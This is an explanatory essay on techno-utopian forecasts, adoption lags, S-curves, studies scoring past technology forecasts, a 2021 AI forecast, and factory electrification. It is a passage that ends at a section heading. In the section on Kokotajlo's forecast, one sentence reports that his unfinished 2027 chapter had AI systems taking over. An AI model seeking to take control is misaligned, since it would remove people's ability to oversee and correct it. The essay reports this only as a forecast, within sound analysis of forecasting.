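# Techno-utopian forecasts and the gap between what technology can do and what societies adopt

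## What techno-utopian forecasts claim, and the steps from invention to social effect

A techno-utopian forecast is a prediction that a technology will soon, and almost by itself, bring about a much better society. Writers have made such forecasts about steam, electricity, atomic power and the internet, and now make them about artificial intelligence. Many forecasters described the machines fairly well but were wrong about when the social change would come, or whether it would come at all.

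The best-known American example is Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), whose hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that poverty has gone. The novel includes some new technology, such as live concerts heard at home by telephone, but the bigger change is that the nation has peacefully become the only employer, as a by-product of industrial growth. Readers founded hundreds of clubs to promote Bellamy's programme. Howard Segal's history *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985) discusses Bellamy alongside lesser-known Americans of the same period who also equated progress with technological progress.

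The philosopher Bernard Gendron reduced the later version of this belief to four claims: a technological revolution is under way, technological growth will continue, that growth will end scarcity, and the end of scarcity will remove every major social evil. An engineer can judge the first claim, but the last two depend on distribution and politics. Even if the machines work, abundance might not reach everybody, and people with plenty might still mistreat each other.

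*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, is a current forecast about AI. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This comes close to strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best of them, faster and more cheaply, though Amodei's system has no body and acts through a computer. He guesses it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. The possible results he lists include eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

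Much of the essay concerns what would slow this down. Amodei rejects the idea that recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) would transform the world in days. He names five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints such as laws and habits
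- the laws of physics

Amodei compares this to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. The planes are the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process once the other steps have become faster. He expects intelligence to get round many bottlenecks in time, and he thinks medical inventions have an unusually good record of being adopted. But he guesses that only about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy.

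The essay fits the definition of a techno-utopian forecast fairly well on health and badly on politics. Readers disagree about whether it makes the limits on progress too weak or too strong. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of the essay but treats human imperfections and legal constraints as more binding, so it expects slower progress. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't see how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks can't be worked around, given how much intellectual labour such AI systems would supply.

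Amodei counts time from the point when the capability exists. A sequence of separate events follows, and a forecast can be right about some of them and wrong about others.

### One technology, followed all the way

Capability is what a technology can do in a test or demonstration. Karl Benz's petrol-driven three-wheeler ran in 1885, which showed that transport without horses was possible but not that the machine would run reliably. The capability-reliability gap is the difference between succeeding at a task sometimes and succeeding nearly every time. Early motorists carried tools because they expected their cars to break down.

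A capability becomes a product when someone packages it for strangers to use, with a price, instructions and spare parts. Deployment means releasing the capability in such a product, whether or not anyone uses it. Benz was selling cars by the end of the 1880s, but few people bought one. American owners had registered only about 8,000 cars by 1900.

Adoption is the point at which a person or organisation starts to use a product. Americans adopted the car in large numbers after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and repeatedly cut its price. Car registrations reached about 8 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1930. These totals don't measure intensity of use, which is how often, for how long and for which tasks adopters use the product. If each owns one car, a family that drives to church on Sundays adds as much to the total as one that drives to work every day.

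The next step is reorganisation. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, that the car required networks of roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as factories. In 1956, Congress funded the interstate highway system, 71 years after Benz built his three-wheeler. Economists call such spending complementary investment. It covers the redesign, training, data and organisation without which a new technology yields little.

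The social effects of the car include the commuter suburb, the out-of-town shopping centre and many road deaths. These effects also depended on land prices, fuel taxes and planning law, and countries with the same cars built rather different cities.

Diffusion is the spread of use through a population, including the changes in work and rules that make that use worthwhile. The steps overlap, and later ones feed back into earlier ones, as when better roads persuade more people to buy cars. The chain is longest for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions, because each industry has to reorganise in its own way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar chain to AI. Readers of a forecast can usefully ask which step its date refers to. "Cars will replace horses by 1910"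 could refer to a demonstration, to sales or to traffic on the streets of Chicago, and the forecast's accuracy would have been different in each case.

### The S-curve of adoption

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is time in years, and f(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by then. The constant e is 2.718…, t0 is the date when half have adopted, and k sets the speed of adoption. The share grows at a rate of k × f × (1 − f) per year, which is largest at the halfway point and small when almost none or almost all eventual adopters have the product.

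Rearranging the formula gives the time it takes to go from one share to another, which halves if k doubles. Going from 1% to 50% takes ln(99)/k years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, that is about 23 years when k is 0.2 a year.

| Share of eventual adopters | Years after the 1% mark, k = 0.2 | Years after the 1% mark, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 23 | 11.5 |
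| 90% | 34 | 17 |
| 99% | 46 | 23 |

On the slower curve, 10% of people have adopted the product twelve years after adoption reaches 1%. Half have adopted it eleven years later, and this increase can happen without any change to the product.

The economist Zvi Griliches made the S-curve famous in 1957 with data on hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed. Its share of planted acreage in several American states followed the curve closely. Fink and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation. In epidemic models, people learn about a product from those who already use it, so growth depends on contact between users and non-users, which produces the f × (1 − f) term directly. In rank models, adopters differ in how much they gain, so large or skilled firms, which gain most, adopt first and the rest follow.

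The formula has a serious weakness for forecasting because it describes a share of eventual adopters, a total nobody knows in advance. Early figures for a product that will reach everyone can look much the same as those for one that will stall at a tenth of the population. The curve also leaves out how much each adopter uses a technology. When Comin, Hobijn and Rovito included this in their measure in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, they found that technologies no longer followed a logistic path.

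### How long technologies have taken to arrive

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention or first sale and a stated level of use. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They counted a technology as adopted when it first arrived in a country, which happened on average 45 years after its invention.

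Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, as their 2008 draft of the same paper explains. After a technology arrives, its use climbs steeply and then flattens, because the first versions add a lot and later ones add less. If every country follows the same underlying curve, a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn fitted the common part of the curve to American data, allowed for differences in income, and used it to estimate when other countries started. For steam and motor merchant ships, the estimated arrival dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Even the American date is 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, which dates from 1788.

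The method gave plausible and precise results for only 836 of 1,278 pairs of country and technology. In 394 cases, it estimated that the technology arrived more than ten years before it was invented. The average lag in the draft was 47 years and the median was 35, which means that some very long lags pull the average up. The average also includes poor countries, so it's an unreliable guide to how long a rich country will wait for a technology.

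In the draft, technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after their invention, on average. The trend was nearly as steep before 1950 as after it, so computers did not start it. Part of the acceleration may come from the data, which end in 2003. The longest lag that could be recorded for a technology invented in 1983, for example, is 20 years. The sample also includes only technologies that did spread.

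Fink and colleagues have since extended the work to 31 technologies, with an average lag of 41 years. The lags range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 for 4G mobile networks, with the internet at 6. A fairly recent invention can still have a long lag. Solar power took 56 years, counted from the silicon cell of 1954, and electric cars took 37, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The lag also depends on the starting date chosen, since electric cars were on the road before 1900.

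### Arrival and use are different things

Comin returned to the data with Martí Mestieri to study separately when each of 25 technologies reached each of 139 countries and how much each country then used it, after allowing for income (Comin and Mestieri, 2017, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*). The word "adoption" can refer to either. On a graph of use over time, later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right and lighter use shifts it down. "Intensity" of use is measured for the whole country, so it combines the number of adopters with the amount each one uses.

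The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. The table below shows five of the cases, with logarithms converted into percentages.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average intensity, Western level = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
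| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Over two centuries, the lag between new technologies arriving in rich countries and in poor ones shrank, but the gap in how much the two groups used them widened. The widening isn't smooth, as the table shows, and Comin and Mestieri considered whether it was a single break around 1860, but a steady trend fitted somewhat better. When they put both gaps into a model of economic growth, the income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that the telephone would reach every country and still have misjudged its effect on most of them.

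Fink and colleagues report a reversal for the newest technologies. On their measure, developing economies use 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones. But their data for mobile networks count the people a network covers, which measures deployment rather than use. People within range of a mast may not own a phone that can connect or be able to pay for data, so the 135% figure is weaker evidence that the gap in use is closing than it first appears.

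### Amara's law

The most popular saying on the subject, usually dated to 1978, is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It comes from Roy Amara, an American engineer who became president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation.

The S-curve shows how Amara's pattern could arise. In the slow version, with k = 0.2, suppose a forecaster at the 1% mark expects use to rise by a steady 2.5 percentage points a year. She predicts 31% for year 12, when the true figure is 10%. Her forecasts stay too high until about year 27 and are then too low for the next decade, as Amara described. A second forecaster assumes that the early percentage growth rate will continue. He predicts 11% for year 12, close to the true figure, and 100% for year 23, when the true figure is half that. His error is the reverse of Amara's pattern. Whether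 the pattern appears therefore depends on how people forecast, which has to be checked case by case.

Amara's law is hard to test because Amara attached no dates or quantities to it. Its defenders can attribute any disappointment to the short run, however long it lasts, and count a success after forty years as the long run. People also tend to quote the law about technologies that eventually succeeded, and rarely about failures such as passenger airships. A testable version would fix the forecast, the measure and the two dates in advance, say 5 and 30 years, and would include technologies that have been forgotten. Without that, the law is a fair warning against impatience but no reason to believe that any particular disappointment will turn into a success.

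### History written from use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton objects that most histories of technology are histories of invention, which place each machine at the date it first appeared and then move on to the next. A history based on use gives a different picture of the twentieth century. The German army of the Second World War, remembered for tanks and rockets, relied on horses for much of its transport. In the late twentieth century, factories worldwide still made more bicycles than cars each year.

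Edgerton also concludes that heavy use does not prove a technology's importance, because most technologies have alternatives. The right measure is how much worse off people would have been with the next best alternative. He also concludes that because most inventions fail, a history of only the successes makes the success of new technology look more certain than it was. Both points apply to forecasts. A forecaster who compares a new machine with nothing, instead of with a cheap and improving rival, will overstate its effect.

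His focus on use would miss the influence of nuclear weapons, which have shaped strategy since 1945 without anyone firing one in war. Widespread use also comes late, so measuring it reveals less about a technology in its first years. In 1900, when 8,000 cars were registered in the United States, a forecaster who went by use would have studied horses rather than cars.

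## Forecasts for the year 2000, and how often such forecasts come true

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of speculation about the next 33 years. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, and then turned to studying the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by the end of the century. The list is useful for judging forecasters because it is long, it has a fixed date, and they gave some idea of how confident they were.

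### How the 100 innovations fared

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds in a range of sciences independently score each forecast on the list from 1 to 5.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Might still happen, but hasn't yet |
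| 4 | Wrong |
| 5 | So wrong that the judge wondered what the authors were thinking |

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The method was strict about dates, since a technology that judges expected to arrive in 2005 would have earned a 3. It was more lenient about disagreement. If four judges gave a forecast 1 and the other four gave it 3, it passed, although half the panel thought it hadn't come true.

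Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed these results for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many different uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and excavation. The technology for the last of these already existed, since the United States had blasted a large crater in Nevada with a nuclear explosive in 1962, but fallout and public opposition kept it from becoming an ordinary way to dig.

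When Albright divided the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. He asked whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. Some of the computing forecasts were also fairly safe. Large companies already had computers in 1967, so predicting that businesses in general would use them meant extending a visible trend.

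### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their 100 innovations, one could find a "responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they were extremely overconfident.

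Muehlhauser supports this reading with the next list in the book, which contains 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6. If all 25 were less likely than anything on the main list, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the main list's 100 innovations a probability above 5/6. They should have expected at least 83 of them to arrive.

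Muehlhauser also gives reasons to doubt that Kahn and Wiener expected nearly all of the items to happen. They denied that their book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and many of the items are so radical that it's hard to imagine anyone expecting that. Perhaps they meant that 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood" of happening, somewhere between 65% and 90%. Even the bottom of that range implies at least 58 successes, so they would still have been overconfident, though less badly. Muehlhauser still thinks it more likely that they expected nearly all of the items to happen, because of the second list.

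### Predicting machines and predicting their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. People who predicted that things would stay the same did about as well as people who predicted change.

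Wise also found that predictions of the effects of technical change were significantly less accurate than predictions of the change itself. One reason to expect this is that a social effect depends on a chain of steps. Suppose a machine has to work, reach the market and win customers, and then firms have to reorganise. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, a prediction that the machine will work has an 80% chance of being right, but a prediction of the final effect has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴), even though each step was likely.

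Part of the difference may come from how the forecasts were worded. Judges can check whether passenger aircraft crossed the Atlantic, but they could easily disagree about whether air travel had brought nations closer together.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) measured only whether forecast technologies had been developed. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, usually giving 0 or 1 but with partial credit allowed. A statement was fully true if, in any technologically developed country, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies had adopted the system, because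 armies often wait for a military need before they buy.

The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about information technologies were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical ones, the same pattern as in the list from 1967. The scores are good evidence that informed people can sometimes foresee a capability 20 or 30 years ahead, but they don't measure whether people can foresee its use.

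### Why the scores differ so much

A larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), produced a much lower figure. The report, written for Open Philanthropy, examined forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents by governments, industry bodies and research institutes. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

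By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The rate was 41% for population forecasts, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. The low rate for economic forecasts fits Wise's finding, since economic growth is at least one step removed from the technology itself. But about half the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which also did rather poorly elsewhere, and many were not about the effects of technology at all. The team also checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 succeeded.

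Much of the gap between 35% and 0.76 comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti accepted a weapon that arrived 15 years early, which Mullins would usually have marked as a failure, and they didn't require anybody to have adopted it. Mullins's rule also affects comparisons between short and long forecasts. Forecasts of more than 20 years did as well as those of ten, but a 30-year forecast has nine years of leeway on each side and a ten-year forecast has only three. An earlier study from the same firm, which Kott and Perconti cite as Fye and colleagues (2013), used the same 30% allowance and found success rates of 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead and only 14% beyond that. The two results leave it unclear how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead.

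The lowest scores come from the engineer Dan Luu's assessment of professional futurists. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures. He put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Most of the others' predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future for him to give a percentage.

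Luu then looked for people with better records and found a few, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time. He concluded that good forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. This conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise hardly helped. Luu chose his successful forecasters from memory, as he admits, so he may have forgotten experts who were wrong. Wise's larger comparison is better evidence on whether expertise helps.

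| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from the 1990s for 2020 | The system exists somewhere | Average of 0.76 |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
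| Luu | Three futurists with enough clear predictions | Luu's own judgement | 3% to 10% |

### What a percentage can and can't establish

Kurzweil's accuracy rate depends heavily on who scores his predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were "essentially correct", being off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%, a difference far too large to come from a few borderline cases.

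Vague wording gives a scorer this freedom. Albright's judges agreed about the forecast of satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Mullins recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed, and 41% of those her team checked needed a moderate amount or a lot. The judges in all these studies also knew, or could look up, what had happened. Someone who has owned a smartphone may think a vague sentence from 1967 describes one, though a reader in 1967 would have understood it differently.

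Researchers can reduce vagueness by dropping unclear forecasts, but their results then describe only the forecasts they kept. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague and removed caveats from others, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Mullins could not verify over 300 of the forecasts in her study, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate than the rest.

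The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can score 100% by predicting that the sun will rise, while 45% might be excellent on a list of surprising inventions. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in the 1960s how likely they thought each of the 100 innovations was. Mullins did calculate a baseline, estimating that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but she assumed that every predicted event happens at some point within 59 years. That assumption favors the guesser when the event is unlikely, as with human hibernation.

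Mullins's test doesn't support her conclusion that all the forecasting methods beat guessing. She checked for evidence that each method was worse than guessing, and counted the method as a success if she found none. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% baseline, and the sample was too small to show whether they were really worse. Trend analysis did clearly better, with forecasts from numerical trends succeeding 49% of the time.

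Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view of futurists in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics had replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their non-fiction, because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Asimov and Clarke, who were mostly predicting 30 or more years ahead, were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

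Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Karnofsky found many of Asimov's successes impressive. Heinlein's successes included predicting that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky concedes that no clear number separates a good record from a bad one. He argues that these writers were guessing casually, so people who study AI carefully should do better, and that even Asimov's success rate would be high enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

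Luu thinks the futurists' record is bad and that Karnofsky and Arb were wrong to call it anything better. According to a summary, *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he also counts it as evidence against the long-range predictions of longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Luu accuses some of them of rounding the evidence up to fit the prediction, as he found Kurzweil did. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply, favors a very different way of judging track records.

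These scores don't settle the debate about AI for either side. Asimov's 50% is an average over many subjects, so it doesn't show whether a particular new prediction will come true. Karnofsky also assumes that more effort makes forecasts more accurate, which is plausible, but Wise found that expertise helped little. Kurzweil's failed predictions are a good reason not to trust a forecast just because a famous futurist made it, but they don't refute someone else's argument that has better evidence.

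### Too early or too late?

Kurzweil's errors were often on the optimistic side. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so people's remaining lifespan would stop shrinking. Luu notes that Kurzweil put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, when the American figure was about 0.2. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date 18 years later, to 2029.

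Mullins found no general tendency to expect things too soon. Her team subtracted the predicted date from the actual one and concluded that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. But this calculation works only for events that have happened. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 236 had come true at some point and 187 had not. If someone predicted a machine for 1990 and it still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast was at least 28 years too early, but it is missing from the average. Mullins had also dropped twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. Some of the 187 were wrong rather than early, such as forecasts of growth rates that never occurred. Still, her result can't rule out a general tendency to expect things too soon.

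By contrast, the 19 expert forecasts in her sample that came true did so, on average, about six years earlier than predicted. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The study predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942, so at least some of its dates are hard to interpret.

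Forecasts about AI provide better evidence of excessive caution. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The experts gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has also found that experts underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Although these forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, they could still have expected its wider effects too soon.

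### An AI forecast from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote each following year through 2026 as if the earlier years had happened as he described. He said he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

Many of the story's technical predictions held up well. In the story, companies train language models to work as chatbots in 2022 and spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the largest models in 2023. By 2025, companies have shifted their focus from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer, in groups Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026. Kokotajlo later said he had asked what the obvious next step was each time and was lucky with the exact years.

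His political predictions were much darker. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow quickly from 2024. By 2026, the internet would have split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. One religious coalition would have its own email service, social network and payment system.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades Kokotajlo's predictions for the years up to 2024. Its yearly results add up to 19 predictions completely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 completely wrong. The completely correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. On Arb's correctness scale from 0 to 2, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 and Asimov 0.82, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo no more than about three. The grader had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate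 than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI's capabilities. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say the social ones were, overall, not even in the right direction. They expect AI to change society slowly, so the contrast suits their argument. But in *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later forecast, also counts the predicted rise in propaganda as an error. He adds that two events came sooner than in the story. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a high human level in 2022, not 2025.

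Kokotajlo graded his own predictions in an interview with Clara Collier (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). He accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he thinks its extent is hard to measure. He disagreed that he had generally expected AI to spread too fast. His story had hundreds of millions of people regularly talking to chatbots in 2026, and he says the real number is already in the billions. The story also had no visible acceleration in world economic growth.

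The division between good technical predictions and bad social ones is therefore a little too simple. Kokotajlo underestimated the number of users and overestimated how much their use would affect politics. The number of users follows fairly closely from having a cheap product that works. The political effects also depended on the choices of governments, campaigns and technology companies, and Kokotajlo told Collier that many of the companies had stopped taking sides in the way he had expected.

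Selection may also explain part of his success. People went back to this essay because it had done well, and nobody has scored a representative set of AI forecasts from 2021 for comparison. The essay also stops just before the most disputed part of his forecast. In a later comment, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI systems taking over, with runaway technological change following by about 2029. He returned to that period in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by his own organisation, found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

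## Electric motors in factories and the long wait for productivity

An electric motor probably first drove machinery in an American factory in 1883, but productivity, or output for a given input such as an hour of work, didn't rise sharply in American manufacturing until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), published when economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. David argued that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled by electricity, because few factories had motors and fewer still had reorganised around them.

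### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traced the change through what engineers and managers wrote at the time, and David relied on this account. In a steam factory, one engine usually drove everything. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran between floors through holes that could let a fire spread. The network turned from morning to night, even if most of the machines were idle, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

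The first factory owners to install large motors replaced the steam engine with them and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in about 40 shops. Managers could now stop one group without stopping the others, and had more freedom in shaping the building. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belt from a single engine. Within each group, however, the machines still had to line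 up along a shaft.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. Power arrived by wire, so managers could arrange machines in the order the work required. Cranes could travel anywhere overhead because the shafts and belts were gone. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could use lighter structures, often single-storey, and add skylights. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

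These changes mattered far more than the energy savings. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so it reduced the total cost by at most 0.75%. The engineer F. B. Crocker told a meeting in 1901 that manufacturers often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from firms' own reports, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to come forward, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

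### Four decades of motors

The figures below, all from Devine, show how far electricity had spread and what happened to productivity. The electric share is the percentage of the power capacity for driving factory machinery that electric motors provided.

| Year | Electric share | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
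| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, the share of factory power supplied by electric motors more than doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Over the next decade, output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half. In 1929 factories produced 64% more than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

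If motors alone raised productivity, the gains should have started earlier. Devine argues that they came late because unit drive became common only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on which factories used which system, so he inferred the date from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electricity companies. His evidence is reasonable but indirect, and much of the case linking redesigned factories to the productivity surge depends on it.

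### Why owners waited

Many owners already had a good factory, and replacing it with an electric one could raise their costs. Suppose an old steam factory makes a product for $90 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $75, plus $20 to pay for the building and machinery. The owner of the steam factory has already paid for it, so he keeps it and makes the product for $90 instead of $95. A newcomer would have to pay the $20 for either kind of factory, so she chooses electricity at $95 over steam at $110. Both choices make sense, even though the electric factory is the better design. Electricity companies found it harder to win over firms that already generated their own power than firms that were building new plants. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts.

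Electricity was also expensive for large users at first. By 1891 engineers had found that motors were usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but big steam engines were efficient and the young electricity companies could not match their costs. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it for 57%. Over that decade, electricity companies adopted large steam turbines and joined small local systems into regional networks. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the companies largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier to build and finance those networks.

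Unit drive also needed more equipment. A motor for a single machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, while a motor for a group must handle only the average load plus a margin, because the machines rarely all work hard at once. Separate motors therefore often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one group motor.

The design of the machines was another obstacle. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of their products for belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. Engineers argued about group drive and unit drive for thirty years, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still found it difficult to say which was better without knowing all the conditions in the factory. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install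 them free of charge, because customers didn't automatically gain much from using them.

All this was complementary investment. Owners who delayed it lost little at first, because a motor attached to the old shafts saved only part of a fuel bill that was already small.

### How much of the surge came from electricity

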